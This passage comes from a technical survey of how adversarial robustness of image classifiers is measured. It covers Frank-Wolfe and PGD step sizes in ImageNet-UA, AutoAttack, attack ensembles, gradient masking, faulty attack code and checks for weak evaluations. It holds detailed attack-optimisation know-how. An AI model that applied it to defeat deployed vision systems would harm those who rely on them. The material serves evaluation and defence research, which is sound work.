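For the L1 attack, Kang and colleagues replace PGD with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no step size. Returning a picture to an L1 ball while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1 is complicated. Frank-Wolfe avoids this by working out which permitted picture would be worst if the loss were a straight slope:

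1. It sorts the pixels by the size of their gradients.
2. Starting with the largest, it moves each pixel as far as it can go, to 0 or 1, until the L1 budget runs out.
3. It averages the result with the previous picture, giving the new one a weight of $1/t$ at step $t$.

For example, suppose three pixels have values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, gradients of +5, −3 and +1, and a total budget of 1.2. The first pixel rises to 1, which uses 0.8 of the budget. The second falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which uses the remaining 0.4, so the third doesn't change. The weight $1/t$ makes the moves shorter as the search goes on.

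Kang and colleagues also repeated their ImageNet-100 tests with 50 steps instead of 200 and found only minor differences. This suggests that 200 steps were more than enough for this kind of search and a user could save three quarters of the computation. It doesn't show that the attacks found the worst images, because a search stuck at a local maximum will also give the same result after 50 steps as after 200.

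### The 2023 recipe and its reach

Kaufmann and colleagues set each attack's step size by trial, using what they call extensive sweeps. The eight core attacks take 80 to 100 steps on ImageNet, and the ordinary L∞ attack they run for comparison takes 50.

| Attack | Step size | Steps | Reach | Medium ε | High ε | Reach divided by high ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD (L∞) | 0.004 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 | 6.4 |
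| JPEG (L∞) | 0.0024 | 80 | 0.192 | 0.0118 | 0.0235 | 8.2 |
| Elastic (L2) | 0.003 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Wood (L∞) | 0.005 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Glitch (L∞) | 0.005 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 6.4 |
| Kaleidoscope (L∞) | 0.005 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Pixel (L2) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Snow (L2) | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Gabor (L∞) | 0.0025 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 4.2 |

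Most of the attacks can cross their permitted range several times, but Snow and Elastic cannot. Snow's hundred steps add up to 10, which equals its low limit but is less than its medium limit of 15 and its high limit of 25. Elastic can just reach its medium limit but not its high one. If these numbers are correct, neither attack could reach the full distortion at the high level starting from zero, and the benchmark would overstate how well robust models withstand them.

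That conclusion would be premature, because it depends on two details the paper leaves open. One is whether the L2 attacks scale the gradient to length one. If they don't, a step of size 0.1 moves the settings by 0.1 times the length of the gradient, which could be much more or much less than 0.1, so multiplying the step size by the number of steps doesn't show how far the attack can move them.

The starting point matters too. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the settings start at random values, but not how large these values are. If the values are drawn evenly from the whole L2 ball, nearly every start lies close to the edge, because almost all the volume of a ball with thousands of dimensions is near its surface. The attack would then begin at nearly full distortion but would still have to find the right direction. The worst point is typically about 1.4ε from a random point on the edge.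 For Snow at medium, this is 21, about twice the nominal reach.

The sweeps are somewhat reassuring, since a search for the most effective step size should rule out one that is far too small. But the paper lists one step size for all three distortion levels, so the sweeps can't have been used to tune each level separately. The same JPEG step is 61% of the limit at low distortion and 10% at high distortion. A step size that works well for Snow at low distortion may be too small at high distortion.

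Other published settings have similar gaps, including those for attacks with L∞ limits, where PGD normally uses only the sign of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, Wood reaches 0.044 against a medium limit of 0.05, and Elastic reaches 0.18 against 0.25. Among the extra attacks on ImageNet, Prison, Texture and FBM all fall short of their limits at high distortion, with Texture reaching only 0.06 against a limit of 0.2.

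The released code should settle both details, and a short experiment would show whether they matter. A researcher could record the length of $\delta$ at the end of each attack, then repeat the test with steps several times as long. Any effect would appear mainly in the scores of robust models. A standard ResNet-50 classifies only 0.1% of images correctly under medium Snow, so a stronger search could barely lower its score. A ConvNeXt-base trained on L∞ attacks classifies 30.2% correctly, and a stronger search could lower that figure noticeably.

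### What optimisation adds

Kaufmann and colleagues showed the value of the gradient steps by testing several ResNet-50s with the core attacks, both at random settings and after optimisation. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup in the table are training methods that alter or blend the training pictures without attacking them.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimised settings |
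|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2 attacks (ε = 5) | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ attacks (ε = 8/255) | 40.6% | 10.0% |

Optimising the settings reverses the ranking of the networks. The two adversarially trained networks come first under optimised settings but last under random ones, partly because they classify fewer unaltered pictures correctly. A suite without optimisation would therefore lead someone worried about attackers to choose the wrong models.

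Repeated guessing is a much weaker attack than following gradients. In the earlier comparison, random search left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based attack reduced it to 7.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues don't name the model in that comparison, but it is unlikely to be the standard ResNet-50. One random draw at medium distortion already reduces that network's accuracy to 55.2%, and the worst of 1,000 draws should reduce it at least as far. The two comparisons therefore can't be placed on one scale.

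Guessing fails when an attack has many settings. Suppose an attack has 10,000 settings with an L∞ limit, and moving each one to the correct edge of its range raises the loss by one unit, while moving it to the other edge lowers the loss by one unit. The gradient gives all the correct directions at once, so following it raises the loss by 10,000 units. A random choice gets about half the directions right, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. The best of 1,000 random choices raises the loss by about 324 units, or 3% of what the gradient achieves. Brute force works for an attack with a single setting, such as a rotation, because there are no other settings to get right at the same time.

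Optimisation also fits an attack to a particular model. Using 1,000 test pictures, Kaufmann and colleagues optimised attacks against one network and tested the resulting pictures on others. A ResNet-50 averaged 56.4% accuracy under random settings and 13.2% when the attacks used its own gradients. It averaged 43.2% on pictures optimised against a small vision transformer, a different type of network, and 37.0% on pictures optimised against an adversarially trained Swin network. An attacker without access to the model therefore keeps some of the benefit of optimisation, but most of it depends on having that model's gradients.

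### AutoAttack

Step sizes chosen by hand are easy to get wrong, and a developer testing their own defence has little incentive to look for better ones. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove this choice. Its main component, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the step wasn't changed at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. In the example with a single setting, steps of 4 jumped back and forth between 4 and 8. Halving the step to 2 and restarting from 4 takes the attack to the peak at 6. APGD also uses momentum, which reduces zigzagging by carrying part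 of the previous move into the next one.

The second improvement is a loss that still works when the model is extremely confident. A network first gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) uses the logits $z$ directly:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 30 changes none of the model's predictions and leaves DLR at −0.5. But the probability of the correct label is now so close to 1 that, in the 32-bit arithmetic common in such tests, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. An attack that follows cross-entropy would stand still, although the model is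 no more robust than before.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and stops working on a picture as soon as one succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** looks for any mistake.
- **APGD with DLR** aims at several wrong labels in turn.
- **Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB)** looks for the nearest picture that the model gets wrong. It approximates the border between two labels by a flat surface and steps slightly past it. Torchattacks sets this overshoot to 5% by default. After a success, FAB moves back towards the original.
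- **Square** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can expose some models whose gradients are useless.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with both versions of APGD on a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks. At a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 38.9% under PGD, 37.9% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 33.8% after adding the targeted attacks. PGD's steps could easily cover the allowed distance in this test, and automatic step sizes lowered accuracy by only one more point. The targeted attacks lowered it by another four. For an ordinary robust network, then, a well-tuned fixed step size loses little, and adding targeted attacks helps more. The gap between PGD and APGD is far wider for some models that only appear robust.

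AutoAttack doesn't apply directly to Snow or Elastic because its components work on pixels. FAB measures distance between images in an Lp norm, and Square relies on neighbouring values forming patches of an image. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for the brightness of snowflakes. APGD would be easier to adapt, since the attacks in ImageNet-UA also keep $\delta$ within an L2 or L∞ ball. Adapting it would mean applying its updates to $\delta$ and removing the rule that values stay between 0 and 1. Kaufmann and colleagues say that their attacks work with existing optimisation algorithms, and they suggest AutoAttack as a future replacement for the ordinary PGD comparison. The benchmark still uses PGD with fixed steps.

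Computation is no obstacle to a stronger search. The eight core attacks take 740 steps per picture at one distortion level, or about 1,480 passes through the network, one forward and one back per step. On an A100 graphics processor, Kaufmann and colleagues found that most of their attacks were not much slower than PGD with the same number of steps. AutoAttack needs fewer passes on weaker models because it stops working on a picture once it fools the model. In tests with an L∞ limit, Scionis and colleagues recorded an average of 192 passes per picture for a CIFAR-10 model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 for one with 67.8%. Testing a robust model with AutoAttack on a single norm ball can therefore take more than four times as many passes as calculating UA2 at one distortion level.

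### Searching for the smallest successful change

PGD and APGD look for the most harmful change within a fixed limit. A minimum-norm attack reverses the problem and looks for the smallest change that causes any mistake:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that } f(x+\delta)\neq y.$$

FAB, for example, gives each picture a distance instead of a pass or fail, so one run produces the whole robustness curve described in the previous section. These distances can be too large, because a better attack may find a smaller change, but never too small. Adding attacks therefore lowers the curve or leaves it unchanged.

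Scionis and colleagues turn APGD into an attack of this kind. Their version keeps a separate radius for each image, shrinking it after a success and growing it after a failure, so the user doesn't have to set ε beforehand. The step size changes in proportion to the radius.

They then combine this attack with six existing ones. Running every attack from every start would be slow, so they use a greedy procedure to allocate a fixed number of passes. Starting with no attacks, the procedure repeatedly adds passes to the attack that gives the greatest improvement per extra pass. They measure improvement by how much of the area under the accuracy curve the selected attacks remove, as a share of what the whole pool would remove. If the pool cuts the area from 90 to 30 and a selection cuts it to 31.2, the selection removes 58.8 out of 60, or 98%.

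The procedure used 17 defended models to choose the attacks, and Scionis and colleagues tested the resulting ensembles on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures per model. With 12,000 passes per picture, the ensembles scored at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. This comparison favours the ensembles somewhat, because they and the standard for judging them come from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack also gives only one point of the curve per run, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from runs at about ten values of ε.

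Accuracy at the usual limits is a more neutral test. On average, accuracy at these limits was 1.5 points lower after the 12,000-pass ensembles than after AutoAttack for L2 and 0.6 points lower for L1, but 0.2 points higher for L∞. AutoAttack is still hard to beat on L∞, the norm that researchers have studied most. The L2 gap is clearest for one ImageNet model, which got 20.3% of pictures right after AutoAttack and 15.5% after the ensemble. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 passes per picture on this model, so some of the gain may come from the ensemble's larger budget. But on several robust CIFAR-10 models, the smallest L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used more than 6,000.

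For L∞, the procedure gave 8,700 of the 12,000 passes to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. For L2, it gave 4,700 to targeted runs and 4,000 to restarts. Apart from a few short runs, most attacks in the largest ensembles used 600 to 1,000 passes per run (300 to 500 steps), and the rest of the budget went to new starts and targets. Once a run is long enough, starting another is usually more effective than extending it.

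Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smallest ensemble to reject weak defences early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000, the comparison is settled under their test, because further passes can only lower the new model's curve. This doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because an attack outside the pool might lower that model's curve too. All the attacks in the pool need useful gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can't faithfully test a defence that hides its gradients. AutoAttack partly guards against this problem by including Square, which doesn't use gradients.

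A similar search could find the smallest ε at which Elastic or Wood succeeds, giving a full curve for each attack instead of ImageNet-UA's three distortion levels. Scionis and colleagues say their method could include attacks beyond the norm balls, since it needs only a distance for each picture. The search suits Elastic well because the original picture returns when every arrow has length zero. It is less suitable for Prison and Kaleidoscope, whose grey bars and coloured polygons probably remain on the picture even when every setting is zero. If the polygons alone fool the model, the smallest successful ε is zero even though the picture has changed a great deal.

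## How do weak attacks create false confidence, and how are they caught?

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can give the model the altered picture and see the wrong label. A failed attack proves much less, because the model may be robust or the search may have missed a harmful change. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

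For a few models, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy to set beside the upper bound found by attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST model that provably withstands every L∞ change up to 0.3 on at least 93.32% of pictures. AutoAttack left its accuracy at 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. For most models, researchers have only the upper bound, which can be far too high.

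### DINOv2 under a better search

One clear example from ImageNet-UA is DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. Meta did not train it to resist attacks, yet the large version kept 15.3% accuracy under the ordinary L∞ attack at 4/255, while most networks without adversarial training fell to zero. This surprised Kaufmann and colleagues, so they tested the model again with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table shows the results on ImageNet, alongside those for a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks.

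| L∞ limit | Attack | Robust ResNet-50 | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 46.8% | 16.7% |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| | Both APGD attacks | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | PGD | 38.9% | 15.3% |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 37.9% | 0.8% |
| | Both APGD attacks | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 23.9% | 14.4% |
| | APGD, cross-entropy | 22.6% | 0.7% |
| | Both APGD attacks | 18.4% | 0.0% |

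The better search lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by a few points and DINOv2's to zero. The PGD results alone were already a warning sign, because when the distortion limit quadruples, the ResNet-50's accuracy halves but DINOv2's falls only from 16.7% to 14.4%. Against DINOv2, PGD seems to succeed almost at once on most pictures and get stuck on the rest, however large the limit is.

The table also shows that PGD must have failed on the second group. At 2/255, the two APGD attacks found a harmful change for every picture. Those changes are also allowed at 8/255, so a harmful change existed for each of the 14.4% of pictures that PGD failed to break.

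On the 100-class version of ImageNet, relying on PGD would have reversed the ranking of two models. At a distortion of 8/255, a DINOv2 ViT-large had 37.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 15.7% for a robust ResNet-50. After the APGD attacks, DINOv2 had 0.0% and the ResNet-50 had 13.6%.

Kaufmann and colleagues don't explain why PGD failed. The loss is probably not the main cause on full ImageNet, because APGD with cross-entropy, PGD's usual loss, reduced accuracy from 15.3% to 0.8%. Step size is a more likely cause. At 4/255, APGD's first step is about eight times as long as PGD's fixed step of 0.004, which may carry the search out of regions where the gradient is useless. Croce and Hein's tests fit this explanation. Where ordinary PGD beat APGD, the model usually had unhelpful gradients, and the longest step size they tried worked best. On the 100-class dataset, however, the loss or the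 choice of targets must have mattered too, since APGD with cross-entropy still left 17.3% accuracy at 4/255.

### What this means for DINOv2's UA2

DINOv2 ViT-large also has the highest UA2 in the main results, 27.7%. The eight core attacks use PGD with fixed step sizes, like the L∞ attack that failed. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report testing DINOv2 with a stronger search in place of PGD in these attacks, so we can't tell from the paper how much of the 27.7% would remain.

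Some of the eight results look suspicious. DINOv2 classifies 14.3% of pictures correctly under JPEG, while the other networks without adversarial training get at most 0.2%. JPEG is also the core attack that most resembles ordinary pixel noise. DINOv2's results under Snow (14.2%), Pixel (17.2%) and Glitch (17.7%) are also close to its 15.3% under L∞ PGD, which would happen if the search got stuck on much the same pictures each time. The similarity could be a coincidence, and a list of the pictures DINOv2 still classifies correctly under each attack would help to show whether it is.

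DINOv2 does much better under Kaleidoscope (46.2%), Elastic (42.6%) and Wood (39.7%). A fixed group of about 15% of images can't explain these results, and ConvNeXt-V2-huge, on which L∞ PGD works well, has almost the same accuracy under Elastic. Part of DINOv2's score may therefore reflect real robustness.

Its first place is less secure. If a better search reduced accuracy under JPEG to zero and changed nothing else, UA2 would fall to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.8% of an adversarially trained vision transformer. If the search lowered accuracy by 14 points under every attack, UA2 would be about 14%. The second case is only an illustration, but it shows how much the score could depend on the search. A researcher could test this without new attacks by keeping the snow, the warps and the compression noise exactly as they are and replacing only the search for their settings.

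### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when harmful changes to an input exist but the model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. This can happen even when the gradients are computed correctly, so ImageNet-UA's rule that attackers must be able to compute gradients doesn't prevent it.

One cause of weak attacks is the model's overconfidence, which makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. With the model's original scores, nearly all entries of the gradient were zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective. The model classified 79.7% of pictures correctly under APGD with cross-entropy, but 40.2% under the full AutoAttack.

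Other models mask their gradients because of how their developers built them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of those seven completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's developers had set.

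Some of these defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference to the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real defence forwards but pretending, when they calculate the gradient, that the rounding step does nothing. If $g$ is the step and $f$ the classifier, they use

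$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

This works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. For steps that change the picture's format, the attack substitutes a smooth function of similar shape. One such step is thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

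Randomness in a defence can also weaken an attack. One defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and added a random border. The strongest attack its developers tried left accuracy at 32.8%, and they considered it computationally impossible to search over many more sizes and borders. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over random draws at each step to find changes that worked for most of them, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

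PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean the image before classification. Differentiating through this very long calculation gives gradients that shrink or grow out of control. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% by approximating the gradient of the cleaning process.

The two remaining defences were both forms of adversarial training and did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims about either one.

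### Why careful developers still got it wrong

The episode led to better advice, including the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but the advice did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and three co-authors broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to design attacks specifically against them. Croce and Hein found that papers attempting to follow the 2019 guidelines could still overestimate robustness, which they attributed to the need to tune attacks by hand for each defence.

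Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

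Results on four CIFAR-10 models show why a single attack is not enough. Teams led by Pang, Chan and Xiao (not the Xiao who designed StAdv) each built one of the first three. Madry and colleagues, who popularised PGD, built the fourth using adversarial training. All figures are percentages of pictures classified correctly.

| Model | Unaltered | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four attacks | Developers' figure |
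|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

APGD with cross-entropy barely worked against Pang's model, even though it adjusts its step size automatically. Targeted APGD, the same algorithm with a different loss and chosen target classes, succeeded on every image. Against Xiao's model, FAB failed completely, while Square, which uses no gradients, did better than all three gradient-based attacks. The gradient-based attacks gave closely similar results only on Madry's model. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks across all models, never more than 12 points behind the best one.

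On average, the loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared several versions of PGD on 43 models trained against L∞ attacks. The version that was most often the best reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR, the loss that doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Replacing PGD with APGD lowered these figures by only 0.8 and 1.9 points. "Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries", which introduced ImageNet-UA, describes tuning the step sizes of the core attacks but describes no comparison of losses.

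AutoAttack isn't definitive either, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack result next to its best known accuracy, which can come from another attack.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several quick checks can show that an attack is failing. They rely on relationships that must hold for a perfect search, or nearly always hold for a good one. Athalye and colleagues describe most of these checks.

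| Check | Suspicious result | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Take more steps or restart | Accuracy keeps falling | The search ended too early |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | The single step fools the model more often | The longer search gets stuck at a poor local peak |
| Raise ε | Accuracy hardly falls | The search can't use the extra room |
| Remove the limit on ε | Accuracy stays above zero | The attack is faulty or the gradients are useless |
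| Change the loss | Accuracy drops sharply | The first loss is flat, often because the model is overconfident |
| Reuse pictures that fooled another model | They work better than the model's own gradients | Gradient masking |
| Search without gradients | It breaks pictures that PGD could not | Gradient masking |

The third check would have caught DINOv2, changing the loss exposes Pang's model, and Xiao's model fails the last check. Thermometer encoding failed the check that uses pictures made to fool a different model, before anyone had designed an attack specifically for it. Those pictures reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its developers reported 80% under their own white-box attack. An attacker who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who has to guess, so the white-box attack was too weak.

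Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. Croce and Hein found that PGD's progress often levels off after a few steps at a loss well below what APGD reaches, so more steps may reveal nothing. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) discuss defences that inject random noise into a network. They warn that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test, although some masked models show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had said themselves that the list might be incomplete.

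Two of the checks also need care with attacks such as Snow and Pixel. If an attack is limited only by an ordinary norm ball, removing the limit lets the attacker replace a swan with a grey square or a different animal, so any classifier should fail. Pixel can only move blocks towards their average colour, so even without a limit it produces at most a fully pixelated picture, which a good classifier might still recognise. Accuracy above zero would then not be evidence of a faulty attack.

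The transfer tests by Kaufmann and colleagues show a different limitation of the check with another model's pictures. The previous section gave the results for a ResNet-50, and the table adds three more networks. For each network, the last column gives the range over pictures optimised against each of the other three.

| Network under test | Random settings | Its own gradients | Pictures made for other networks |
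|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 13.2% | 37.0–43.2% |
| Small vision transformer | 69.2% | 6.5% | 53.3–60.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 74.7% | 12.2% | 65.3–67.7% |
| Swin-small, trained on L∞ attacks | 58.2% | 21.4% | 50.1–50.4% |

Each network's own gradients were much more effective than borrowed pictures under all eight attacks, so these four networks show no sign of masking. But DINOv2 wasn't one of them, and the check would probably have missed its problem anyway. The check can detect an inflated accuracy only if it is higher than the accuracy measured with borrowed pictures. Borrowed JPEG pictures left accuracies of 62% to 79%, so they could hardly expose a model that gets 14.3% right under JPEG when the true figure is zero. The check caught thermometer encoding because its developers claimed 80%.

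Random search has the same weakness in this suite, because it finds so few harmful settings that it would reveal false robustness only in a model that seems extraordinarily robust. A more effective gradient-free search, like Square for pixels, would be a better check, but ImageNet-UA doesn't include one for the core attacks. For these attacks, changing the loss and raising ε are probably the most informative checks, and both need only small changes to the settings or the code.

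Another approach is to examine how the attack ran as well as the final accuracy. Maura Pintor and colleagues proposed automatic tests for this in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022). One easily overlooked fault the tests check for is that an attack may find a picture that fools the model, keep searching, and return a later picture that doesn't. The evaluator then records a failure even though the attack succeeded.

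### Faulty attack software

An attack can also be weak because of its code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of models. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack gets the same budget of forward and backward passes. The software also saves the best altered picture each attack finds during its run, which many libraries fail to do.

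For each network, Cinà and colleagues plot accuracy against ε for every attack. The lowest accuracy that any attack achieves at each ε forms a lower envelope. An attack's local optimality depends on the area between its curve and this envelope, rescaled so that 1 means the two coincide. For example, if the best attack leaves 40% accuracy at some ε and another leaves 55%, the 15-point gap adds to the second attack's area and lowers its local optimality. An attack's global optimality is its average local optimality over the networks.

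APGD was among the strongest attacks, but only in some libraries. On CIFAR-10, it scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues say such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crash under certain conditions or mix up the numbering of the labels. A developer could therefore report in good faith that a model withstands APGD after running a version much weaker than the published algorithm.

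The name of an attack is thus not enough to judge a result, so an evaluator should first test the attack code on a model whose robust accuracy is well established. If PGD leaves Madry's model with 60% accuracy at the usual distortion limit, where AutoAttack leaves 44%, something is wrong with the PGD attack.

AttackBench has three limits. The envelope is only as low as the best attack in the collection, so an attack can score close to 1 on a network where every attack in the collection does poorly. The benchmark tests gradient-based attacks, which may well fail together when a model masks its gradients. It also ranks attacks only within the usual norms, so it can't be used to judge an implementation of Snow or Wood.

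### Automatic screening for masked gradients

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes open-source software that tries to flag unreliable results quickly, before the compute-intensive attacks start. It combines three signals: the average length of the loss gradient, the difference between attacks with and without access to the model, and the effect of noise on the gradient. If at least two exceed their thresholds, the software flags the model. Talluri, an independent researcher, reports that this screening catches 92% of known cases of masking.

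That 92% detection rate means eleven out of only twelve configurations, and Talluri set the gradient signal's threshold so that it would reach at least 92% on them. The rate also doesn't measure false alarms, and the tests use only CIFAR-10 models.

The gradient signal seems doubtful. It treats a large average gradient as a sign of masking, but an overconfident model such as the one by Atzmon and colleagues has near-zero gradients and would pass this part of the test. In one experiment, the signal flagged two of ten models from RobustBench. The flag on one of them, by Wong and colleagues, was probably a false alarm, because the model looks normal in Croce and Hein's results. There, the three gradient-based attacks left it with 43.2% to 45.9% accuracy, and Square, which should be weaker, left it with 53.3%.

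Talluri also tested the ten models with several kinds of attack. The paper's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the body gives that gap as 11.2 points and uses 23.5 points for the drop from accuracy under L∞ attacks to accuracy under the worst norm. Until someone repeats the work independently, the software's results are better treated as a reason for further checks than as conclusive.

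### Why more kinds of attack don't help

AutoAttack's four attacks all search the same set of permitted pictures, so one can make up for another's mistakes, as Square did for FAB in Xiao's case. A suite with nineteen attacks may seem to offer the same safeguard against weak ones, but that depends on whether its attacks also search the same set.

The eight core attacks in ImageNet-UA search eight different sets, each with a single method. If PGD misses a harmful snowfall, the warping attack can't find it, because no warp produces snow. Averaging doesn't remove the error either. Let $r_A$ be the model's true accuracy against attack $A$ and $g_A$ the amount by which the search overstates it. The measured score is then

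$$\mathrm{UA2}_{\text{measured}}=\frac18\sum_A r_A+\frac18\sum_A g_A,\qquad g_A\ge 0 .$$

A failed search always makes the model look more robust than it is, so averaging doesn't cancel these errors. Random errors tend to cancel because some are positive and some negative.

These failures are also likely to occur together, and the more consistently PGD fails on a model, the more broadly robust the model seems. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 10% against every attack, but PGD gets stuck on another 15% of the pictures each time. The measured average accuracy is then 25%, whether the test uses eight attacks or eighty. If PGD gets stuck on the same pictures every time, even union accuracy is at least 15% when it should be no more than 10%.

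New kinds of attack are still worth adding, because they can reveal weaknesses that no search through the existing ones would find. A second search through the existing attacks can instead find weaknesses that the first search missed. The two options take about the same amount of computation here. On ImageNet, running all eleven extra attacks takes 600 gradient steps per picture, and repeating the eight core attacks with another loss takes 740. For DINOv2, the repeat would be the more useful experiment.

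## Does robustness to one norm carry over to other attacks?

Robustness to one norm partly carries over to other attacks. Training a network on one kind of pixel noise usually also makes it harder to fool with warps, snow or compression noise, but it remains much weaker against these attacks than a network trained on them. In both versions of ImageNet-UA, L2 training carried over better than the more common L∞ training. The size of this advantage depends on the dataset, the distortion limit used in training and, in the 2023 version, a single attack.

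### Stronger L∞ training stops helping

Kang and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, covering eight attacks at several strengths, and tested each network on all eight. The architecture and data stayed the same, so differences in the results come mainly from the training attack. The table shows the networks trained on L∞ or L2 attacks. None of these networks trained on any of the six attacks in mUAR. Distortion limits are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

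| Training attack and limit | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | UAR against L∞ | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 150 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
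| L2, 300 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

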